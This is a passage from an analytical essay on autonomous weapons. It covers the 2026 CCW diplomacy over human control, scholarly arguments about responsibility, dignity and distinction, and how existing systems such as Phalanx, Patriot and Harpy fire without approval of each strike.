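Austria's delegate told the committee that humans "must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems" and that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations. A few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and important paragraphs had been dropped. Austria still considered the common understanding a considerable achievement and a solid basis for negotiating a protocol.

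Russia welcomed the same report and said that its position had not changed. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, including for compliance with IHL. It also called human control important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but wanted to leave its forms and methods to each state. Austria and Russia both joined the consensus and support human control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree on whether anyone outside a country may judge if its control is adequate.

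### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Before it began, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

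The parties agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, by 2028. A group of governmental experts will work out its content and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Agreeing to elaborate an instrument is a weaker commitment than agreeing to negotiate a treaty, because the work could end in a political declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

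The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/57, calling on CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee backed the stronger call to negotiate an instrument.

Those 163 votes are good evidence that most governments want negotiations, but much weaker evidence of what they want the negotiations to produce. A government could vote for the resolution hoping for a total ban or for a few modest rules on testing and chains of command. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that had declared they were ready to negotiate from the Group's text. Those 66 are just over half of the CCW's members, and even they would be starting from a text that allows indirect control.

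### Which claim the record supports

The claim about human responsibility has the strongest support. States endorsed it in 2019 and repeated it in 2026, and governments that disputed nearly every other paragraph did not contest it. It was also easy to accept because it rules out no particular weapon.

The record also supports the control claim, but only in a weak form. None of the 128 parties blocked a text under which control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. But Israel, Australia and Türkiye regard this as a description of how armed forces comply with existing rules, while Norway and Pakistan wanted a real ability to restrain a weapon after launch. If the text requires only that someone consider the likely effects before activating the weapon, the agreement covers much less than campaigners usually mean by human control.

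The text agreed at the talks provides almost no support for the claim that a person must approve each strike. It covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and it sets conditions for using them lawfully. If states had agreed to require approval for each strike, they would have had to prohibit all of these weapons instead of regulating them. The text's acceptance of indirect control settles the matter, because a weapon under purely indirect control attacks without anyone approving the particular strike. The text also allows control that is not constant, but this alone would not rule out an approval requirement, since a single moment of approval is not constant control either.

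A defender of the expert consensus might answer that the talks don't show what experts think. The United States, Russia and Israel have large armed forces and want freedom to develop new weapons, so they hold up a treaty to protect those interests. Their own scientists and lawyers may privately side with the campaigners.

This is largely right about the treaty. A government's refusal to negotiate binding rules is weak evidence of what specialists in that country think, so the outcome of the Review Conference does not prove that experts are divided. The same reasoning applies to the agreements. A government's vote in New York or its acceptance of a paragraph in Geneva is not an expert opinion either, so the 163 states cannot be counted as evidence of an expert consensus.

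The objection also conflates the dispute over a binding treaty with the dispute over direct human control, which divided delegations differently. Ireland and Belgium were among the seven sponsors of a binding instrument, and both accepted that human control need not be direct. The ICRC, which wants a treaty and has no weapons programme to protect, reads existing law in the same way. The delegate of the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, proposed wording under which people exercise control "directly or indirectly", through measures before or during use. Both institutions offer specialist views and have no army, though two institutions are a very small sample. National interest can't easily explain why they, and some of the treaty's keenest supporters, did not call for a person to approve each strike.

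Singapore's argument about air defence and Finland's about the point of no return also deserve an answer, whatever their governments' motives. People who study air defence systems can check whether a crew has time to judge an incoming missile.

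## Arguments among lawyers, philosophers and engineers

Several arguments that delegations now make in Geneva appeared in scholarly papers before the CCW's first informal meetings on autonomous weapons. The papers give fuller reasons than an open letter or a survey answer can, so they show what might change each author's mind.

Some of the scholars who want a human decision are close allies. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) recalls founding ICRAC, the network behind the strictest definition of human control, with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow in September 2009. In its mission statement, the network proposed discussing the principle that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". But Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow give different reasons, and not all of those reasons support the approval claim.

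### Who is responsible when a weapon commits a crime?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft correctly detected the surrender but attacked anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom a court should try when an AI does it.

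Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, and rejected all three. The programmers may have warned buyers about the system's limits, and they could not predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience. The commander's orders influenced the machine but did not determine what it did. The machine can't be meaningfully punished unless it can suffer, which Sparrow doubted would ever be possible. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not mature enough to take the blame. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

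Sparrow's argument depends on the responsibility claim but gives the approval claim only limited support. He thought that "fire and forget" weapons, which pursue a target without immediate human control, raised no new ethical questions. A commander who uses one accepts the risk that it will go astray, as with long-range artillery. For more independent machines, he thought that requiring an operator to approve any use of lethal force would avoid the problem only "in the short-to-medium term". He expected that battles would become too fast for people, enemies would attack the radio links, and states would be under pressure to let the machines decide. He also doubted that a pilot who destroys an aircraft because an AI wrongly labelled it hostile would always be to blame.

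Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answered with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller consider Kony clearly responsible for the killings. An adult who gives a learner the keys to a car and fails to supervise is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive. They argue that the officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are likewise responsible for its unjust killings.

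Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may still be nobody's fault, and explain this by comparing a weapon with a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, which they call its tolerance level and which takes into account the bridge's cost, its value and who bears the risk. If the bridge collapses in conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the user or the regulator is responsible. If it collapses after rain expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame. For some technologies, a single failure shows very little. If regulators allow a drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, they need records from many patients to tell whether it meets the standard. Simpson and Müller therefore give public authorities a duty to regulate how autonomous weapons are designed and made.

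This is a good answer to much of Sparrow's argument, because a state that skips testing can't blame the machine. It is less convincing when nobody can estimate how often a weapon will fail. Such estimates are harder to make for a weapon than for a bridge, because an enemy will look for the weapon's weaknesses. In either case, holding people responsible for testing and deploying a weapon does not require someone to approve each strike.

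### Is there a duty not to delegate killing?

Asaro defends the approval claim, arguing that a human must judge whether lethal force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case", even if an automated process performs measurably better than people. Like Article 36, he thinks approval alone is not enough. The person giving it needs training, information and time to deliberate, and must be accountable.

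Much of Asaro's case is legal. States wrote international humanitarian law for people, who have to interpret it. For example, civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to support one side against the other. To apply these conditions, someone has to understand the tactical situation and the person's reasons for acting. Asaro contrasts this with chess, where computers succeeded because the rules leave nothing to interpret.

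He also compares a lethal decision to a trial. Defendants have a right to challenge both how a court applies a rule and the rule itself, and he believes only human judges can properly consider such a challenge. An automated court would therefore be unjust even if it made fewer mistakes. He applies the same reasoning to the chain of command. An officer can pass the authority to kill only to a subordinate who can also take on the duty to use it properly, which a machine can't do.

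Even Asaro, one of the clearest defenders of human approval, does not insist on it for every weapon. He would let states debate whether a treaty should exempt borderline cases such as anti-ballistic missile defences, reactive armour and "supervisory systems". He might therefore accept the ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles.

The best reply to Asaro's legal argument is that IHL may require human judgement without requiring it immediately before each strike. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful human command* opens with Asaro's conditions for a legitimate decision and asks whether people could meet them in advance. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they become unable to choose. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" that authorises certain actions in certain circumstances. They would first work with the weapon in exercises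 and simulations, which could slow down a very fast engagement so that they could think through each decision. An officer who prepares this way might deliberate far more than one who has ten seconds to press a button.

The medical comparison is imperfect because patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders decide about strangers who have not consented. An advance directive can also become outdated if the target area changes before the strike. Devitt leaves the specific legal limits for each weapon to later work.

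Asaro also holds that delegating the decision is wrong in itself. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom he quotes, found this objection hard to answer because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". Asaro replied that the principle is already implicit in IHL and in the right to due process. If he is right, their dispute is partly about law, and Devitt's question about timing still needs an answer.

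### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked of these weapons both "can they do it" and "should they do it". Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, did not require the weapons to be perfectly accurate, and called human compliance with international humanitarian law "appallingly low". He suggested a version of the Turing test in which experts would try to tell from the results of attacks whether a machine or a person had chosen the targets. A machine would pass if its results consistently matched or beat those of humans.

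But Heyns would prohibit fully autonomous weapons even if they passed this test, chose targets better than people and could save many lives, because he thought a computer with the power of life and death over humans violates their dignity. He had earlier called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Some CCW parties have since adopted this reasoning, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms "reduce people to data points" and that machines can't understand the value of a life.

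Heyns accepted autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", meaning that humans remain the real decision makers to the extent that someone can be held accountable if things go wrong. He did not argue that a human must approve every strike, and he thought a blanket ban on all autonomy in the use of force would be too blunt. His argument therefore supports the control claim, and he limited it to force used against people.

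Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and Respect* (2016), added an argument related to dignity, that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. Critics doubt that dignity separates these weapons from ones that armies already use. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". An artillery crew firing from 20 kilometres away can kill a soldier without knowing he exists, and without anyone weighing the value of his life. If his death is not an affront to his dignity, it is hard to explain why adding a computer would make it one.

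A defender of the dignity argument could answer that an artillery crew at least decides to fire at a particular place and time. That sets artillery apart from a weapon that roams for hours, but much less from one that searches a single field for two minutes. The defender could also say that artillery violates dignity too, but would then have to condemn much of ordinary warfare.

People who appeal to dignity may not mean the same thing by it. Amanda Sharkey (2018) compared different accounts of the term and examined how they relate to the case against killer robots. The argument is still useful to campaigners because better software can't make it obsolete. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* lists strategic, military and ethical concerns, several of which depend on how the weapons perform. But the appeal to dignity gives people who don't share the intuition behind it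 little reason to change their minds.

### Can a machine recognise a civilian?

The objection that depends most on performance comes from Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) argued that robots lack three things they would need to comply with the rule of distinction. Their sensors may detect a human but reveal little else about the person. Programmers have no definition of a civilian they can code, because the law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant and relies partly on common sense. Robots also lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to interpret what they see. His example was the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks enemy radars but can't tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or a school roof.

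Sharkey also distinguished an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is one software can help with, such as choosing a bomb that kills 50 children at a nearby school instead of 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, and he thought accountable human commanders must make that decision.

From this he concluded that states should ban autonomous lethal targeting by "free-ranging robots". For weapons that roam and attack people, such a ban comes close to the approval claim, because a person would have to choose the targets. But his argument about distinction depends on the limits of technology. In 2012 he expected machines to manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, and he conceded in a footnote that an unexpected breakthrough could change his mind. Human Rights Watch made a stronger claim in *Losing Humanity* (2012) when it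 said that a robot could not understand the intentions that distinguish a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant.

In the most developed recent reply, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) argues that the rule mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. For example, an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may be unlawful to use near a building site, but probably not in an empty desert. Even near the building site, an attack could be lawful if the tanks being targeted were important enough, no available weapon was more discriminating and the expected civilian harm was not excessive. The weapon's limits therefore affect when and where a commander may use it, but they don't justify a complete ban.

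Wood also disputes the idea that machines must read minds. The law protects soldiers who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, for instance by dropping their weapons and raising their hands. He says machines can reliably recognise such patterns and some autonomous platforms already do. He thinks they can also compare clothing with enemy uniforms. If this holds in combat as well as in tests, part of Sharkey's 2012 argument is out of date.

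It is harder to tell whether a wounded soldier can still fight. Wood points out that the law judges people by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman in a trench can see and hear a wounded enemy, so he has to take more into account than a helicopter crew does. This reasoning seems to let an army reduce its duties by sending an autonomous weapon that perceives very little. The rule of precautions limits this by requiring commanders to choose their means of attack to minimise civilian harm. On Wood's account, then, humans exercise much of the important judgement when they choose the weapon.

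Sharkey and Wood may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sharkey thought machines would perform worst in insurgencies, while Wood's easiest cases come from wars between regular armies with uniforms and recognisable vehicles. Both could accept a weapon that attacks tanks in an empty desert, and both have reason to worry about one that searches for fighters in a crowded city.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

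In a passage Sharkey quotes, the roboticist Ronald Arkin said he was convinced that autonomous robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". He argued that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, whereas a robot feels none of these and can take the risk of waiting, since no one dies if it is destroyed. According to Asaro, Arkin proposed translating IHL and the rules of engagement into software constraints, with an "ethical governor" to block any action identified as prohibited.

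Sharkey objected that this software depended on sensors and recognition systems that others had yet to develop. The governor could not itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier. He also objected to calling a robot "ethical". If the law forces a stingy care home owner to install a thermostat to keep residents warm, humans made the decision to protect them, and nobody would call the thermostat moral. His point about language is fair, but it doesn't defeat Arkin's main claim, because a family whose house is spared has little reason to care whether the weapon deserves to be called ethical.

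Asaro's reply is stronger. If software can recognise civilians better than soldiers can, an army could use it to advise soldiers and still leave the decision to them. Remote control also removes much of the fear that makes soldiers shoot too soon, without automating the choice to kill. These two measures would keep much of the benefit Arkin hopes for while satisfying the approval claim.

However, in a 2007 paper that also opposes these weapons, Sparrow identifies two situations in which an adviser would not be enough. An enemy may cut the link between the weapon and its operator, or the operator may have too little time to respond. Advice also helps only if people use it well, and experiments on automation bias can test whether they do. Asaro would presumably accept some military disadvantage to keep a human making the decision. Arkin's supporters could answer that this may also harm civilians,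 if the machine would have made fewer mistakes without the human.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), AI researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues say they expect autonomous weapons to make war more likely, even if the weapons kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. Their reason is that a government that loses fewer soldiers faces less opposition at home, and this problem would get worse as the weapons improved. They recommend keeping a significant human presence on the battlefield and avoiding weapons that operate independently of people.

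Requiring a human to approve every strike would do little to solve this problem, since operators could do so from a safe office and the war would still carry little political risk. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that "human-in-the-loop" is becoming a meaningless phrase that manufacturers and armed forces use to reassure the public. Their prediction of more frequent wars is less certain than their reasoning makes it sound, because governments also avoid wars for reasons other than casualties.

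### Is existing law enough?

Anderson and Waxman thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be "unworkable as well as ethically questionable". They expected the technology to arrive gradually and believed that some systems would be precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. They still wanted the weapons regulated, and urged the United States to shape international norms before other countries settled on either a harmful ban or "few or no constraints at all". Michael Schmitt, another legal scholar, argued in a 2013 article subtitled "A Reply to the Critics" that existing law was adequate.

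On responsibility, Anderson and Waxman argued that trials after the fact are only one of many ways to enforce the law of war, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce civilian deaths. Sharkey answered that without clear accountability, people would have less reason to obey the law and more civilians could die. Both sides appeal to the number of civilian deaths, so better evidence about what makes armed forces obey the law could narrow the disagreement.

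Asaro disputed the assumption that autonomous weapons were inevitable. He pointed out that even the light bulb succeeded only after many failures and depended on the spread of electricity supply, and that a state can build a technology without adopting it. Armed forces now use many weapons that meet the functional definition, so his argument no longer shows that states can prevent their adoption. But he said a ban could apply to weapons already in use, as the landmine ban did.

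O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, sees a deeper conflict between two ideas of security. Some people seek security through having the latest weapons and reinterpret legal norms that get in the way. Others hold that security depends on respect for legal principles derived from fundamental moral ones. The contrast is useful, but it doesn't describe everyone who prefers existing law. Wood, for example, thinks critics have misread the rule of distinction and does not ask anyone to loosen it.

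A more practical objection to relying on existing law is that states check their own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon would break the law. In a 2013 UN report, Heyns called this "internal introspection, not external inspection" and noted that it relies on good faith. He also wrote that experts had made strong arguments for regulating the intent behind a weapon or its use instead of the technology. Someone could therefore agree with Wood about what the law regulates and still want outsiders to check whether states obey it.

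The engineer Mary Cummings has proposed certifying autonomous weapons instead of requiring "meaningful human control". Her proposal partly resembles Simpson and Müller's idea of public licensing. Tests can show how often a weapon makes certain mistakes, whereas a promise of human control may show very little about the results. But a certificate applies to a type of weapon, not to a particular attack. Similarly, regulators can license a drug, but a doctor still has to decide whether it is right for a given patient. Certification would therefore best support a claim of human control if commanders also had to judge whether to use the weapon in each place and on each occasion.

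### Human control through planning and limits

Paul Scharre wrote in 2011, in a passage Asaro quotes, that restraints on autonomous weapons were essential but that making weapons "fail safely" was harder. Jamming, malfunctions, civilians and enemies who adapt can create situations the designers did not expect, and software lacks the common sense to cope with them. In a later primer, he and Michael Horowitz accordingly looked for control in informed decisions, testing and training, and did not require a person to approve every strike. Merel Ekelhof, who complained that nobody knew what meaningful human control meant in practice, also looked for control in the wider process by which armed forces plan attacks.

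Scharre's best-known example, which Devitt retells in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, seems at first to support a stricter rule. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, although a weapon programmed to kill lawful targets might have. The story suggests that following the law is not always enough and that human judgement can spare someone the law would allow soldiers to kill.

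A person could have saved the girl by refusing to approve the strike. But a weapon limited to attacking tanks would not have attacked her either, even if no one had to approve its strikes. A limit that would reliably protect her is much harder to find for weapons that target people, because her actions made her a possible target.

In another of Devitt's examples of how autonomy after launch might help, a child walks into a building after someone has fired a weapon at it. A conventional weapon would continue, but a more capable one might detect the child and abort. Devitt thinks preventing the harm seems just, even though no human made the final decision. She also describes a drone that normally relies on several checks, including confirmation by a human operator. If it loses contact and has only its own camera, there may no longer be good enough reason to attack, and it may need to withdraw.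 Letting software call off an attack, as in both examples, is easier to defend than letting it start one.

Other scholars separate weapons by their targets and purpose. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons aimed at equipment, but restrict it for lethal systems and for future weapons that could seriously endanger peace. The ICRC takes a similar position.

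### Which disagreements could better machines settle?

If independent trials showed that an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers did in the same situations, that would greatly strengthen Arkin's case and Wood's claim that machines can recognise surrender. Sharkey would have to reconsider his argument about distinction, though he would still worry about proportionality and accountability. Careful tests can help to establish whether a weapon can recognise raised hands through smoke, and whether a tired soldier would do better.

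The same trials would not settle every factual dispute. Simmons-Edler and colleagues predict that capable weapons will make war more frequent, and a more accurate weapon would give them more reason to worry. Testing that prediction would require evidence about how governments decide to go to war.

Accuracy wouldn't settle what the law requires either. Asaro thinks IHL implicitly requires a person to decide on each use of lethal force, while Wood thinks IHL's limits depend on how commanders use a weapon in a particular place. Both could accept the trial results without changing their reading of the law. Trials can't establish how long before a strike someone must make the legal judgement. States could resolve this by treaty, and courts could clarify it over time.

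Some of the disagreement is about values. Heyns considered the possibility that fully autonomous weapons would save many lives and still rejected them. Asaro says that no level of performance would justify replacing human judgement. Someone who mainly cares about reducing deaths would find it very hard to defend refusing a weapon that halves them. Sparrow doesn't fit neatly on either side, because he worries that nobody could be held responsible for an unjust killing by an independent machine. Better accuracy would make such killings rarer, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for the ones that remain.

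Sharkey and Asaro both called for a ban in 2012. Better technology could weaken Sharkey's objection about distinguishing civilians from combatants, but not Asaro's main objection. Two specialists who support human approval today might therefore disagree about it in ten years without either changing their values.

### Where the scholars stand

Some of these authors estimated how their colleagues were divided. Asaro wrote in 2012 that most people, and "a number of scholars, lawyers, military officers, and engineers", agreed that lethal systems should not be autonomous, but he cited no survey. In 2015 Simpson and Müller said that most writers argued against using killer robots in war. Their estimate is more persuasive because they were defending the minority view. Still, it describes an older philosophical debate about whether such weapons are permissible, and a writer could oppose the weapons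 without thinking that a person must approve every strike.

The table shows which positions these scholars hold, not how common each position is among experts. The scholars were not chosen as a representative sample, and several of them worked together. "Unclear" means the work discussed does not settle the author's position.

| Scholar | Must a person approve each lethal strike? | Must humans control use and effects? | Must humans remain responsible? | In the author's words |
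|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asaro | Yes, with possible exemptions such as missile defence | Yes | Yes | "human decision regarding those lives in each and every use of force" |
| Noel Sharkey | In effect, for free-ranging robots | Yes | Yes | "ban autonomous lethal targeting by robots" |
| Sparrow (2007) | Only a temporary solution | Unclear for existing weapons | Yes | "someone can be justly held responsible for deaths" |
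| Heyns | No, if humans keep meaningful control | Yes, over force against people | Yes | "full autonomy in force delivery should not be allowed" |
| Arkin, quoted by Noel Sharkey | No | Unclear | Unclear | "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of" |
| Anderson and Waxman, quoted by Asaro and Noel Sharkey | No | They want norms, but not a ban | Yes, but not mainly through criminal trials | "just one of many mechanisms" (on trials after the fact) |
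| Simpson and Müller | No | Yes, through design standards and regulation | Yes, though some deaths may be nobody's fault | "a public responsibility to regulate killer robots’ design and manufacture" |
| Scharre, quoted by Asaro | No, judging by his later primer | Yes | Unclear | "Restraints on autonomous weapons to ensure ethical engagements are essential" |
| Devitt, in *Meaningful human command* | No | Yes, including through decisions made in advance | Yes | "without necessarily requiring constant direct control" |
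| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | "in cooperation with humans" |
| Wood | No | Yes, through limits on use | Unclear | "not concerned with regulating weapons, but rather uses of weapons" |

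## Weapons in service that attack without approval of each strike

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that fire without a person approving each strike. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 can engage targets without direct human involvement. In another 50, the software only advises a person, who decides whether to engage. For 31, mostly air defences, the researchers couldn't tell whether the system fires by itself. The remaining 24 are nearly all unarmed surveillance systems.

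The 49 are types of system, and some probably never entered service. Manufacturers designed all 17 vehicle protection systems in the survey to fire by themselves, for example, but armed forces were using only seven. The software compared what a sensor detected with stored descriptions of targets, a method that SIPRI traces to the 1970s. It could not learn new targets after launch or detect civilians nearby, so people had to consider civilians before they switched the weapon on.

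### Close-in guns and other last-second defences

The Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun, is a warship's last defence against missiles. Its software checks the course and speed of each object the radar detects, and the gun engages only those heading for the ship within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. If there are several, guns of this kind generally engage the most imminent threat first. Once a commander has decided to activate the Phalanx, it fires in automatic mode without waiting for an order, while an operator watches and can stop it.

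None of these checks identifies the object. Larger air defences often send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, called identification friend or foe (IFF), but close-in guns rarely have this equipment. IFF can also only confirm a friend, since an aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, civilian or have faulty equipment. A friendly pilot near a Phalanx in automatic mode depends on the crew and on flying at a speed or in a direction that the system doesn't treat as a threat.

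Phalanx can also defend a ship against surface craft such as fast attack boats, which carry people. The land-based version fires only at incoming projectiles, mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong target is higher on land, according to SIPRI.

Active protection systems do the same job for tanks. They detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and usually fire a small rocket or a blast of shot at it. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. One that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. No crew could approve or even supervise a shot in that time. The crew can switch the system off, so a human is on the loop for the system as a whole but out of the loop for any single engagement. Many of these systems use explosives, which can endanger people near the tank.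 According to SIPRI, this was one of the US military's concerns about adopting them, although Israel's Trophy system reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014.

Naval mines are older and cruder. A modern mine lies in the water until its sensors detect a signal such as a ship's magnetic field or engine noise, and then it explodes, perhaps months after it was laid. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) observes that, apart from landmines, autonomy in targeting began mostly at sea and in the air, where there is less clutter to confuse a sensor.

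### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is an American missile system that defends an area on land, and Aegis is a combat system that connects a warship's radars and missiles. Both reach much further than a Phalanx, into airspace that airliners and friendly aircraft also use.

Their radars track objects, and the software classifies each track, mainly by its speed and path. It may also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Crews enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark zones where it is safe to fire. The system then ranks the threats. In one mode a person must approve every launch, but in automatic mode the system launches at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

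Commanders choose the mode according to the danger. For Patriot, the choice depends on the type of threat and how close it is, while SIPRI reports that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending themselves against anti-ship cruise missiles. The automatic mode exists for speed. The British Rapier system needs six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, so an operator who took ten seconds to think would more than double that time.

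Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were too broad, and the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was not working. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. US investigators concluded that Patriot had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

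A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but over Iraq there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

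These incidents are weaker evidence against automatic fire than they appear. Software misclassified the Tornado as a missile, but a human crew saw the missile symbol coming towards them and decided to launch, so a rule that a human must approve each strike would not have saved the aircraft. Better classification software might have, and so might a crew with the time and training to doubt the symbol. In 1988, Aegis correctly showed the crew of the USS Vincennes that an Iranian airliner was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but they took it for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

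### Has air defence already changed what control means?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue against the view, common among specialists, that air defences are unproblematic because crews use them within strict limits. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined four systems involved in shooting down airliners or friendly military aircraft. They concluded that as designers automated more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. Their remaining role was "minimal but impossibly complex", since an operator who does almost nothing for hours may have seconds to overrule a computer.

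Bode and Watts call human control of air defence systems "meaningless" in two ways. The systems are too fast and their tasks too complex for operators to deliberate. The meaning of control has also shrunk over the years, as each new automated feature made a smaller human role seem normal. They believe this has produced an unspoken norm about how little control is acceptable, which undermines the standard diplomats are trying to write down. In Geneva, Singapore cited air defence as a reason not to require human intervention throughout an operation, which is the kind of influence Bode and Watts had in mind.

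Their remedy is a treaty requiring the operator to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to abort and to question the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. These conditions would not always require approving each launch, but they apply at the moment of use, so good testing and planning could not replace them.

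The detailed case studies are convincing evidence of how supervision can fail, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Bode and Watts picked those four systems because they had been involved in disasters, and a count of correct interceptions, or of launches that an operator rightly stopped, might give a different impression. The claim about an unspoken norm is also hard to test, because the equipment would look the same whether officers drifted into accepting a smaller role, as Bode and Watts think, or accepted it deliberately after considering the alternative, which is sometimes a missile hitting the ship. If they did drift, however, the spread of these systems is poor evidence that experts have judged them acceptable.

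### Harpy and other loitering munitions

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, attacks radars. Before launch, its users program the area where it may attack. The weapon flies there, switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, and looks for a match. When it finds one, it dives into the radar and explodes. Weapons of this type may follow stored rules about which radar to attack first, and go on to a secondary target if they can't find the preferred one. People decide the area and the kind of target, but nobody approves the particular radar, and the original Harpy has no mode that would let anyone do so.

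In 2017 SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack a target by themselves, all of them Israeli. One worked only this way. The other three, including the Harop and the Harpy NG, could also work under human supervision, and their users seemed to reserve full autonomy for attacks on air defences. For targets such as armoured vehicles, an operator supervised the weapon and could call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

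SIPRI calls this second mode "human-in-the-loop". But being able to stop an attack only puts a person "on the loop", so the label doesn't show that anyone approved a strike. Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in April 2016, when its Harops hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus full of volunteers.

Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all began work on autonomous loitering munitions and cancelled them. Cost, technical problems and controversy over letting the weapon choose its target all contributed, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. One of the American programmes ended in 2007, two years before Asaro and his colleagues founded ICRAC. Evidently some military professionals, without campaigners prompting them, wanted more control than a Harpy offers.

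The market has grown since. Simmons-Edler and colleagues counted at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries by 2024, including at least 14 whose specifications suggested that they could follow or attack individual people autonomously. Manufacturers write specifications partly to sell weapons, though, and governments are often vague about whether anyone has used these autonomous modes in war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that loitering munitions typically need no human control after launch, whereas SIPRI had found seven years earlier that the large majority flew under remote control. Practice may have changed in between, but it is also easy to confuse what a weapon can do with how soldiers use it.

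### Drones in Ukraine

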